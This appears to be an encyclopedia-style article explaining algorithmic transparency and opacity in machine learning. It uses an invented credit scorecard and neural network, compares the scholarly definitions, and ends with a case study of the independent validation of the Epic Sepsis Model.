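# Algorithmic transparency and algorithmic opacity in the machine learning systems organisations use

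## What it means to trace a system and what it means to see its criteria

Algorithmic transparency and algorithmic opacity are properties of the computer systems that organisations use to score, rank, classify and write. Both terms are used mostly about machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from past examples, without a programmer having to write it. Hospitals use such systems to warn staff about patients who may be getting worse, cities use them to pick welfare files for investigation, social media companies use them to order the posts in a feed, and lenders use them to decide on loans. Concern about how these systems work dates from the 1970s, when automated scoring of consumer credit spread.

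Scholars disagree about whether transparency and opacity are opposites. Under the definitions below, one system can have both properties, because machine learning relies on a procedure that people write and a set of numbers that the procedure produces.

The learning algorithm is the procedure that trains the model. It starts with provisional, often random, values for the model's parameters, also called weights. Choosing these starting values is called initialisation. The algorithm then compares the model's outputs with known answers and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. When the adjustments stop, the result is the trained model, which an organisation runs on new cases.

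A system is transparent, in the sense of traceable, if someone can follow and check each step from the initialisation, through the data and the training, to a given output. A model is opaque if even the people who made it cannot see its criteria. Criteria are the features of a case that the output depends on, with their relative weight, in terms that a person can grasp.

Both definitions resemble others in the literature. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) reports that high-level principles documents for AI define transparency as the property that makes traceability and monitoring possible. Other texts also include explanation. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) calls for records that explain why a system behaves as it does, and a recital in the Council of the European Union's text of the AI Act includes both traceability and explainability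 under "transparency". There is a good reason to leave explanation out of the definition, because whether a complete trace explains anything can then be investigated rather than settled by definition.

The nearest match for opacity comes from research on organisations. Faraj, Pachidi and Sayegh (2018), in *Working and Organizing in the Age of the Learning Algorithm*, point out that even when a learning algorithm's code is simple and readable, its developers may not know how it arrived at a result.

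### A scorecard that anyone can read

Take an invented lender that scores applicants with one line of arithmetic:

z = 0.8 × income − 1.5 × missed payments − 1.0

Income is in tens of thousands. The lender turns z into a probability of repayment with the standard formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). It approves the loan when p is 0.5 or more, which happens exactly when z is zero or more.

For an applicant who earns 30,000 and has missed one payment, z = 2.4 − 1.5 − 1.0 = −0.1, so the probability is 0.475 and the lender refuses. If the applicant had missed no payments, z would have been 1.4 and the probability 0.80.

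The scorecard shows why the applicant was refused. It deducts 1.5 points for a missed payment and adds 0.8 for each 10,000 of income, so one missed payment offsets 18,750 of income. An applicant with one missed payment needs an income of at least 31,250 to be approved, and this applicant fell short by 1,250. Anyone who thinks a single missed payment should count for less can dispute its weight without knowing the scorecard's history.

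The three numbers in the formula are parameters, and a learning algorithm may well have set them. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the usual update step: new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope. The slope is the rate at which the model's error would grow as that weight grew, and the learning rate is a small constant that keeps the steps short. In a scorecard of this type, under the usual measure of error, the slope for each weight is (predicted probability − true outcome) × the input that the weight multiplies.

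Suppose the algorithm has reached the numbers above and next processes the record of a past borrower who had an income of 30,000 and one missed payment, and who repaid. The true outcome is 1 and the model predicted 0.475, so the prediction minus the outcome is −0.525. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on income rises from 0.8 to 0.958, the weight on missed payments from −1.5 to −1.448, and the constant from −1.0 to −0.948. The model now gives this borrower a probability of 0.62. Training repeats this step many times, over thousands of borrowers, until the numbers barely change.

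### The same procedure with 100,601 parameters

The lender could replace the scorecard with a neural network that takes in 300 facts about each applicant and passes them through two hidden layers of 200 units each. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result. In a common design, it passes on zero if the sum is negative. The first layer has 300 × 200 weights and 200 constants, or 60,200 parameters. The second has 200 × 200 weights and 200 constants, or 40,200 parameters, and the output adds 201. The total is 100,601 parameters, which is small for a modern network.

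The learning algorithm takes the same kind of step for 100,601 numbers as it did for three, and its code remains short. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, describe the training of such networks as transparent because the rule is public and well understood, and students in a first course often have to program it themselves.

In the scorecard a missed payment has one weight, but in the trained network it has 200, one for each unit of the first layer, and it reaches the output along 200 × 200 = 40,000 paths. A path contributes only when both units on it are active for that applicant, which also depends on the other 299 inputs. A missed payment may therefore lower the score sharply for one applicant, barely change it for another, and even raise it for a third. No single number in the file is the weight of a missed payment. An engineer can open the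 file and look at any parameter, but Duede and Davey call this a numerically trivial kind of transparency, because nobody can survey all the values.

Size alone does not explain this opacity, as a comparison by Duede and Davey shows. In 1977 Appel and Haken proved the four colour theorem with a program that checked whether each of 1,834 graphs could be coloured with four colours without giving neighbours the same colour. The run took over a month, and no human can go through it all. But Appel and Haken could say at any point what the program was doing and why, because they had written its criteria and it carried out the check they would have made by hand. Duede and Davey then imagine a network that has learned from examples to sort graphs into colourable and not colourable, and has never yet got one wrong. An observer could say which graph the network was processing but not how it was assessing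 the graph, because nobody wrote its criteria.

The code of the lender's learning algorithm likewise contains no criteria for judging loans. It only prescribes a way to reduce error, so with other data it would fit a model to X-rays or shopping baskets. Whatever criteria the network has come from the interaction of the data, the starting values and a very long series of small steps. A person can therefore understand perfectly how the lender obtained the model without knowing what the model relies on.

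Stein and Raidl think that even the word "understand" is too strong here. They separate prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the patterns a trained model has picked up, from learning opacity, which is a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training. They accept that a researcher who has the learning algorithm, its settings, the data and the source code has a complete representation of the process, but argue that the researcher still cannot foresee its course. They illustrate this kind of sensitivity to starting values with a rule from population biology, in which you take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Anybody can check each round on a calculator, but nobody would have guessed that ten rounds lead from 0.51 to 0.530 and from 0.52 to 0.996.

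Networks show a similar sensitivity. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which researchers changed only the spread of the random starting weights. In one, the test error differed by up to 12%, and in another, the network learned from one starting scheme but not the other. Feedback increases this sensitivity, because each update depends on all the current weights and alters the slopes for the next update. This limits what Duede and Davey's claim can mean without refuting it. The training procedure is clear in the sense that people can read the rule and verify every application of it, but this helps them little in predicting which model it will produce.

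### What a full trace contains, and what a replay gives

A full trace of the lender's network starts with the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its "random" choices, including the starting weights. It also includes the exact version of the data, the order in which the algorithm went through it, the code and its settings, and each update. For every later decision, it includes the version of the model used, the applicant's 300 inputs and the output. Training takes a million updates if the algorithm goes through 50,000 past loans 20 times and makes one update per loan on each pass. Each update can alter all 100,601 parameters, which makes up to about 100 billion small changes. The lender does not need to store these changes if it can reproduce them exactly by running the training again.

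This proviso is harder to meet than it looks. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), a study of models that divide money among investments, describes repeated training runs with the same configuration, seed and device. Their excess returns on test data ranged from −83.1% to +306.7%. The starting weights were identical to the last bit, but the graphics processor did its sums in varying order, which matters because computers round after each operation. For example, when 1,000 + 4 + 4 is rounded to three significant digits at each step, adding from the left gives 1,000, while adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Such differences could grow over 1,200 training episodes. Fixing the order makes the runs match but slows them somewhat.

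Recording the seed in a log file is therefore not enough to trace a training run. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) adds that the shuffling of the data must also be fixed, and warns that even a careful set-up does not generally give bit-for-bit matches across different processors or software versions. When many machines share the work, a replay on a single device must also use the same data in the same order. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run designed for audit, ensures this by deriving the whole sequence from the seed and the lists of source texts. These are all engineering problems with known solutions, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* mentions a group of researchers who reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. For large language models, the main obstacle is the cost of training them a second time.

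Labels are also a weak point, because a log entry that reads "model version 3" is reliable only if nobody changes the file behind the name. A digest, a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents, changes whenever the contents do. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, examined the documentation of 47 platforms that developers use to release software and AI systems. None of them recorded by default a digest of the full configuration that shapes an AI system's behaviour, meaning the model version together with its instructions, tools and other settings. Of the 27 platforms that serve models and agents, 16 gave this configuration a version number. Many organisations that believe they can trace their systems can probably trace only the version labels.

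Suppose, though, that the lender has done everything right. An auditor reruns the training, obtains the same 100,601 parameters, enters the refused applicant's 300 inputs and gets the same output, say 0.475. The auditor now knows that this model produced the refusal, that it was trained on this data, and that nobody altered the weights or the score along the way. The replay's roughly 100,000 multiplications and additions fully account for why the score was 0.475 and not 0.80, but the auditor could not point to any step and say "because of the missed payment". The replay therefore does not identify a reason that the applicant could contest or a manager could really endorse.

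With a working replay, the auditor can also change an input and run the model again. If removing the missed payment raises the output above 0.5, the missed payment made the difference for this applicant. This is useful, and it fits the view in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that people often overstate technical opacity, since an organisation can disclose a lot about even the most opaque model. But the auditor is still far from knowing the model's criteria, because three hundred inputs make 44,850 pairs that might matter jointly, and what holds for one applicant may not hold for the next. Opacity is best thought of as a matter of degree, and such tests can reduce it.

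### Four combinations

Because the two properties vary independently, a system can be in any of four positions.

| | People can read the criteria | Nobody can read the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **Traceable** | The lender's scorecard, with its data, fitting code and decision log on file | The lender's network, with everything on file that a matching rerun needs |
| **Not traceable** | A scorecard in an old spreadsheet, with three legible numbers and no record of their origin | A network that the lender acquired in a merger, whose training data and logs no longer exist |

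The old spreadsheet has visible criteria that cannot be traced, which is odd but probably not rare. Its reader can see that a missed payment lowers the score by 1.5 points and can object to that, but cannot find out whether the figure came from the lender's own customers, customers in another country, or a guess.

Secrecy is not in the table because it can apply to any of the four. A bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", when it could find out the reasons, is an example of what *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls shallow opacity. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the usual excuses are trade secrets and the fear that applicants will game the system. The customer gets the same uninformative letter whether the bank is withholding its reasons or has none to give, but the remedies differ. A disclosure order can make the bank release reasons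 it is withholding, but it cannot produce criteria that nobody at the bank has ever seen.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of these one is dealing with. Faraj and colleagues recount that Occupy Wall Street activists accused Twitter of keeping their movement off its list of trending topics. The engineers denied any censorship, but the activists could not check this for themselves. The engineers could explain the code they had written but not why the topic had failed to trend.

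Opacity also does not relieve anyone of responsibility. In *Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction*, Coron and Porcher (2026) study two personnel algorithms at a large French company. In their review of earlier research, they note that opacity often enters during development, when organisations put efficiency or predictive power ahead of clarity. The invented lender, for example, had a readable scorecard and chose to replace it.

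### What happened, and on what grounds

A manager, auditor, regulator or court that has to check a decision needs to know what happened and on what grounds the decision was made. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, draws much the same distinction. In this guidance, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it made a decision, and interpretability "why". The question about grounds covers both "how" and "why". NIST also uses "transparency" more broadly, for how far information about a system is available to the people who deal with it.

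Tracing what happened means establishing which version of the model ran, on which inputs, whether those inputs were correct, and whether a person changed the result afterwards. Establishing the grounds for a decision means finding out which features of the applicant's case counted, how heavily, and whether the lender may lawfully count them. Each inquiry can reveal faults that the other misses. If the network has learned to use a combination of address and spending that stands in for ethnicity, the refusal will still be discriminatory even if the log is flawless, with the right inputs and the authorised model. With the scorecard, a clerk who enters one missed payment for an applicant who has none lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.475 and turns an approval into a refusal, and studying the formula will not reveal the mistake.

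## Are transparency and opacity opposites? The competing definitions

Whether a system can be transparent and opaque at the same time depends on what the two words mean, and researchers define them in several incompatible ways. The invented lender provides a test for each definition. Its scorecard has two weights and a constant, and its network has 100,601 parameters and a complete trace. A good definition should distinguish the scorecard from the network, and it should also reflect that the network's trace is of some use to an auditor.

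### One scale with two ends

In ordinary speech, "opaque" means "not transparent". Langer and König follow this usage in *Introducing a Multi-Stakeholder Perspective on Opacity, Transparency and Strategies to Reduce Opacity*, a review of the software employers use to screen applicants, plan shifts and set pay. They place opacity and transparency at opposite ends of a continuum. By their definition, a system is opaque when people do not know or understand its inputs, cannot see how the inputs relate to the outputs, and get no further explanation of a given output.

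By this measure the lender's scorecard is near the transparent end of the scale. The network is near the opaque end, because the lender knows all 300 inputs but cannot say how they relate to the score or explain a refusal. The scale ranks the two correctly, but its three components do not cover whether an auditor can find out where a model came from. If the lender lost its training data and logs, an auditor could no longer find this out. The network's position on the scale would not change, because the lender would know as much as before about the inputs, their relation to the score and the reasons for a refusal.

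Langer and König's example of automated job interviews is also hard to place on a single scale. Such a system may combine one program that extracts words, gestures and voice pitch from a video with another that compares the results with those of earlier applicants. Every word, frame and second of sound can become an input, and data preparation condenses them into quantities with no obvious meaning. Langer and König point out that making one program transparent does not necessarily help with the other. The employer's product then has two positions on the scale, and an applicant would learn very little from their average.

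### Where the opacity comes from

Langer and König take their account of the causes of opacity from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the most influential article on the subject. Burrell distinguishes three causes: secrecy by companies and states, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between how learning algorithms optimise over many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

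Burrell illustrates the mismatch with two small programs. One is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two loops and a 7 as a bar with a slanting stroke, but the network does not divide the task into such parts. The other is a spam filter that gives each word in an email a weight and ignores word order. A person recognises an offer of a share in a stranger's fortune as a familiar kind of fraud, but the filter has no such category and relies on the weights of many words, some of them ordinary.

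Each of the spam filter's weights is as easy to read as the scorecard's, but the scorecard has only two, while the filter has one for every word in its vocabulary. A reader can inspect any of these weights and still be unable to explain, in terms that would make sense in an argument, why the filter blocked a message. Being able to read a model's parameters is therefore not enough to understand its criteria, even when the model is a simple weighted sum.

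Burrell's three causes of opacity fit the lender well. If the bank will not show the scorecard to an applicant, the cause is secrecy. If the applicant sees it but cannot understand 1 / (1 + e^−z), the cause is illiteracy. Langer and König note that even a linear regression can be opaque to people with no background in statistics. Once the bank has published the scorecard and somebody has explained the formula, nothing remains hidden. If the bank did the same with the network, the third cause, the mismatch, would remain for the applicant, the teacher and the bank's own engineers. Only the mismatch produces opacity in the strict sense.

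*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* fairly points out that Burrell never defines opacity. A list of its causes helps in choosing a remedy but does not settle whether a network with a complete trace counts as transparent, opaque or both.

### Several things to be transparent about

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* divides transparency into three forms that can occur separately, so a system can be transparent in one way and opaque in another. Transparency and opacity therefore don't fit on a single scale, although Creel, the paper's author, calls them "two sides of the same coin".

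Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Climate models tend to lose it as programmers add local fixes that make the software run but have no basis in climate theory. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey gained some of it when they computed the same function with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the program.

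A machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it, and Creel applies functional transparency to both. The lender's trace gives nearly complete run transparency, and functional and structural transparency of the learning algorithm. For the trained model, it gives the arithmetic of every unit but no high-level rule that leads from an applicant to a score. Creel finds the same gap in networks that classify images.

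Transparency and opacity are therefore opposites within any one of Creel's forms, but a system can have one form of transparency and lack another. The traced network, for example, has run transparency but not functional transparency. Of all the definitions, Creel's comes closest to passing both parts of the test.

Creel also explains why more tracing will not close the gap. Zachary Lipton, whose definition Creel discusses, calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The scorecard meets this definition because it takes about a minute with a pocket calculator. The network needs 100,200 multiplications for one applicant. At five seconds each, they would take 139 hours, or about three and a half working weeks. Creel objects that, even if this counts as a reasonable time, following one input to its output does not amount to knowing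 the model. Even a tangled program may have one path that is easy to follow, such as one that immediately returns an error message.

Some methods supply part of what is missing. LIME, a program for explaining the outputs of other models, would take the refused applicant's record, observe how the network scores similar cases, and fit a small weighted sum that matches those scores. In Creel's medical example, a doctor gets a line such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the grounds for a flu diagnosis. Creel counts this as functional transparency about a single decision, but adds that the original system never constructs such a sum.

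In another case, Google researchers made an image network generate pictures of dumbbells, and the dumbbells had arms attached. The researchers suspected that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel classifies this as run transparency because it exposed a feature of the training photographs. That classification is debatable, since the pictures also exposed one of the network's criteria for identifying dumbbells. Creel describes repairing such cases by retraining the network with pictures of dumbbells on their own, which requires control of the data as well as knowledge of the criterion.

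### Transparent to whom, and for what

Opacity can also be a relation between a process and a person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys worked out this idea for computer simulations. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recounts that about thirty years ago Humphreys saw that neural networks raised a question already familiar from Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they too were inscrutable in practice.

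*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The first condition is very easy to meet. The scorecard is opaque to a clerk who has not opened the file, but only until the clerk reads it.

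The stronger condition depends on what counts as relevant. If it includes all of the up to 100 billion small changes made in training, the network is essentially opaque to everyone. But an auditor who only wants to know whether anybody tampered with the score needs just the digests, the inputs and the result of a replay, all of which they can know. The network can therefore be opaque or not to the same auditor at the same time, depending on what the auditor is trying to justify. Humphreys's definition specifies the person and the time but leaves the purpose implicit.

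Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, try to pin down the relevant elements. An algorithm has an input, a procedure and an output, and they call it opaque to an agent at a time if the agent lacks a justification for any of these. In a slightly simplified version of their notation:

opaque = ¬K(input) ∨ ¬□(procedure) ∨ ¬B(output)

Here ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". K means that the agent knows the data, □ that the agent has evidence for the procedure, and B that the agent believes the output. The three conditions are independent in principle, so there are eight combinations, seven of which count as opaque. Kubyshkina and Petrolo give the example of someone using a face-recognition network. The user may not know which images the developers trained it on, may not know what its hidden layers do, or may know that two photographs show the same person when the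 network classifies them as different people.

This definition gives odd results for the lender. An applicant who has checked her record and followed the scorecard's arithmetic may still be convinced that she would repay. Because she does not believe the output, the scorecard is opaque to her, although she understands it perfectly. An engineer who assembled the network's training data may know what a hidden layer computes and believe the scores because they have done well in tests. That engineer seems to meet all three conditions, which would make the network transparent to someone who cannot name its criteria. Kubyshkina and Petrolo could reply that evidence for the procedure has to include whatever the network has learned. But their example of missing evidence is a user who does not know what a convolution, a standard operation in image networks, is, and that user could learn this from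 a textbook.

A definition from the ethics of technology explicitly ties transparency to a purpose. Under it, something is transparent to an audience when the audience can obtain and understand enough relevant information about it for that purpose. If the purpose is moral, the information must be enough to show how the system serves or conflicts with the values at stake. Transparency in this sense differs from openness, which is an attitude. A secretive organisation's system can become transparent through a leak, and an open organisation may publish documents that nobody can follow.

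Whether each of the lender's two models is transparent depends on who needs to understand it. A scorecard without a history is transparent to an applicant who wants to contest a weight, but not to an auditor who wants to know where the weight came from. The traced network is transparent to the auditor but not to the applicant. Calling either model "transparent" is therefore incomplete without saying to whom. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that algorithms cannot be accountable without a critical audience.

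This approach is weak because any system counts as transparent if the purpose is modest enough. The bank's letter, for example, is enough to tell a customer that the bank has turned down the loan. Langer and König list five groups with a stake in such systems (users, affected people, deployers, developers and regulators), and the groups' purposes conflict. Whoever chooses the audience and the purpose therefore largely decides whether the system counts as transparent.

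### Opaque models with transparent training

There is an argument that opaque models can even make their own production more transparent. The programmers who write conventional software understand it far better than outsiders do, and their employer can exploit this advantage. With a trained model, the data scientists who configured the training do not know what the parameters mean either. They know more than outsiders only about how the data was collected, how the model was chosen and configured, and how the features were selected. An organisation can disclose all of this, and if the law requires it to, an outside auditor with the same access to the training process understands the model about as well as the people who built it.

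This paradox of transparent training is plausible in the lender's case. Suppose a credit officer had set the scorecard's weights by hand, from long experience. Only the officer would know why a missed payment lowers the score by 1.5 points, and an auditor would have to trust the officer's explanation. Nobody at the bank has such private knowledge of the network's weights. Twitter's engineers were in a similar position when they could not say why Occupy Wall Street had failed to trend. With the same access, the activists might have learned nearly as much as the engineers did.

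The argument shows that opacity need not give insiders an unfair advantage if they are as ignorant as everyone else, but it doesn't show that anyone can check the grounds of a decision. It probably also underrates what insiders learn. They have seen failed runs and odd test cases, and they have the resources to retrain the model and see what changes. The whole benefit also depends on compulsory audits. Without them, the organisation can use the model's opacity as another excuse for disclosing nothing.

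### Kroll's objection: no system is wholly inscrutable

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that calling a system a black box is a category error, because the reasons for its behaviour lie not in the machinery but with the people who chose its purpose and methods and decided it was good enough to use. Overseers can understand a system intensionally, through its goals and design, and extensionally, through its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll borrows these terms from logic, where one can define a collection by a rule or by listing its members. He attributes any remaining opacity to the power that those who control the system hold over those it affects.

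Much of this is right. The lender's managers can say why they replaced the scorecard, which alternatives they rejected, what error rate they accepted and how they tested the network. If they cannot, they are at fault, and Kroll wants a theory of software malpractice for such cases. Kroll also considers failing to make a system reproducible a choice. The investment models support this, since their developers could have made the diverging training runs match.

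Extensional study can reveal a lot without access to the criteria. Kroll's example is COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll notes that this gap follows mathematically when arrest rates differ between the groups and a score must mean the same risk for everybody.

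Suppose, for example, that a score gives a high rating to some people in each of two groups of 1,000. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags this way are later re-arrested, and it flags 60% of all who are re-arrested. If 500 people in one group are re-arrested, the score flags 300 of them and 200 of the 500 who are not (40%). If 250 people in the other group are re-arrested, it flags 150 of them and 100 of the 750 who are not (13%). The calculation is the same for any model with these rates, whether or not anybody can read it.

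Kroll's approach helps much less with a single decision. The refused applicant can find out why the lender uses a network but not why she was refused. Kroll accepts this and argues that policy should reveal the assumptions and choices behind a system rather than seek an explanation for each behaviour. Explanations can be "just-so" stories, and people tend to believe a machine's wrong answer more when it comes with a plausible reason.

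One of Kroll's examples, however, seems to require the knowledge that is missing. Kroll imagines a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes, which correlates with income, and holds that careful validation should lead the lender to reject it. If clothing is among the network's 300 inputs, the lender can remove it. If the network has derived an equivalent criterion from addresses and purchases, somebody first has to discover that criterion, which tests may reveal. But Kroll grants that audits can never guarantee to uncover a system's mechanisms, and that how to test machine learning systems from the inside is far from settled.

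Kroll also concedes that the mechanisms of learning technologies are generally hard to understand, but calls the resulting barrier illusory because somebody chose to build the system that way. A choice can still have real consequences. The lender chose to give up its scorecard, and its engineers now cannot see the network's criteria. Kroll makes a good case that no system is wholly inscrutable, but this does not refute the narrower claim that a particular trained model's criteria are invisible.

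### Seeing a system without understanding it

Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, share Kroll's distrust of disclosure but accept that creators cannot always understand their own systems. They write that when Google's photo application labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with total access to the system could not say precisely where the fault lay. They use "transparency" to mean the ideal of making a system visible to hold it to account, and they list ten limitations of this ideal.

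Several of these apply to the lender. An applicant may spot an unfair weight in the scorecard, but that changes nothing unless someone with power acts on it. Organisations can also hide things by revealing too much, for example by printing their records on hundreds of reams of paper. A lender would do the same if it answered a complaint with the complete training history of its network. Publication also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, and most have neither the time nor the training.

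Ananny and Crawford also object that systems change, so even full disclosure of code and data gives only a snapshot. This is a strong objection to publishing once, but a weak one to traceability. If the organisation continuously maintains a log that ties each decision to a version of the model, an auditor can examine the system as it was when the decision was made.

Their alternative is to look across a system instead of inside it, at the people, institutions and practices that surround the code. For the lender, this would include the clerk who enters missed payments, the manager who can override a refusal, and the office that handles complaints. The advice is sound, but looking inside can still be necessary. Ananny and Crawford conclude that it is "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient", but they also say that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. They take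 a harder line than Kroll on systems whose failures cannot be accounted for even by people with a total view, and suggest asking whether anyone should build such systems at all.

### Which accounts allow both, and what each would count as a cure

The definitions disagree less than they seem to. Transparency and opacity are opposites when both words refer to the same aspect of a system, the same person and the same purpose. A system can be both transparent and opaque if one word refers to its steps and the other to its criteria. A real dispute remains over what would remedy the network's opacity.

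| Account | Can the traced network be both at once? | What would count as a cure |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and König: one continuum | No, it has one position on the scale | Anything that reveals inputs, relations or reasons |
| Burrell: three causes | Yes, if "transparent" means that the bank keeps nothing secret | Disclosure for secrecy and teaching for illiteracy; neither removes the mismatch |
| Creel: three forms | Yes, in different forms | A method that supplies the missing form, such as LIME for one decision |
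| Humphreys: relative to a person and a time | Only for different people or times, once it is settled what is relevant | Learning the relevant elements; none if the opacity is essential |
| Kubyshkina and Petrolo: input, procedure, output | Only for different people or times | A justification for whichever part lacks one |
| Audience and purpose | Yes, for different audiences or purposes | Information that is enough for the purpose in hand |
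| Transparent training | Yes, and the opacity helps | Compulsory outside audits, which leave the model opaque |
| Kroll: the fallacy of inscrutability | No, since no system is wholly opaque | Documented design, testing and responsibility for failures |

Remedies for opacity can conflict. Creel would count a short list of reasons from LIME as a partial success, while Kroll would ask whether it improves anyone's decisions or only makes them more confident. Replacing the network with the scorecard would satisfy nearly everyone listed, but the lender would lose any accuracy the network had gained.

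Another approach is to protect people from the effects of opacity rather than try to remove it. *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* (2021) separates "outward" transparency, about the relations between a system, its developers, its users and the media, from transparency about the system's inner workings, which is often much harder to achieve. The article proposes that people who cannot understand how a system reached an output should at least be able to challenge it. The applicant the network refused could then correct a wrong entry in her record or ask the bank to have a person reconsider the decision, though she would have to make her case without knowing what counted against her.

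## A hospital alarm whose criteria the vendor kept secret

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model relies on the same arithmetic as the invented lender's scorecard. It runs inside the electronic health record software sold by its maker, Epic Systems. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts Epic's share of US hospitals and health systems at 56%. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which an alert goes off.

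### A formula that its maker could read

Epic released the first version in 2018. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes that version as a penalised logistic regression. Logistic regression, the method used for the scorecard, converts a weighted sum into a probability. "Penalised" means that training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for large weights, for example λ × the sum of the squared weights, where a larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero. The penalty limits how much the model relies on chance patterns in the training data, but the finished model is still a weighted sum.

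Epic trained the model on records from three health care organisations. The features included age and other personal details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. The model used many more features than the lender's two, but Epic's staff could list each one with its weight. Anything outsiders could not see was therefore hidden by secrecy, the first of Burrell's three causes, and the model was not opaque in the strict sense.

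The extent of the secrecy is disputed. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes a statement in which Epic told critics that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and the inputs on their own systems. Epic added that it posted accuracy figures and information about the training on a website for customers. If so, a hospital with a capable data team could have read the criteria. But patients, rival vendors and researchers without a customer's access could not, and nothing in the statement suggests that the nurse who received an alert saw any weights.

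### The first outside test

In 2021 *JAMA Internal Medicine* published what researchers at the University of Michigan described as the first independent validation. They looked back at 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the scores with what happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

They first measured discrimination, the model's ability to tell the two groups of patients apart. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's documents and other data it had reported with some health systems gave 0.76 to 0.83.

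At Michigan a score of six or more set off an alert. The published totals give these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The alarm missed 67% of the sepsis cases although it went off for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Even these figures overstate how useful it was, because clinicians had noticed many of the cases themselves. Of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in good time, and those are the patients an alert could have helped.

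Epic objected that Michigan had skipped the tuning that should come before real use and had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to flag many patients. The threshold was within the range of five to eight that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but could only have increased the number of missed cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

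In the University of Michigan account, Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, attributes the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to the definition of sepsis and its timing. Epic had identified sepsis in its training data from hospital billing codes, and had dated its onset to the moment when a clinician intervened. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News (2021) that the model had in effect learned which patients the hospital would bill for sepsis.

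### Was the alarm copying the doctors?

If a model uses doctors' orders as features, its predictions can look accurate because the orders already reflect the doctors' suspicions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using data from 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, using only the scores up to a different point in the stay each time.

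| Scores included | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model and the patients are the same in all three rows. With the strictest cut-off, the alarm did no better than chance. Blood cultures made the biggest difference. When Kamran and colleagues ignored only the scores that came after a culture order, the AUC fell to 0.53. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

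Part of this drop has an innocent explanation, which is that the record contains less early in a stay, and any model does worse with less information. The median number of orders was 22 at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model without any features that reflect doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell between the second cut-off and the third, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the comparison model lost 0.09, so scarce data may account for more than half of the drop. The rest fits Kamran and colleagues' suspicion that Epic's model relied on what clinicians were doing, particularly since antibiotics were among its features.

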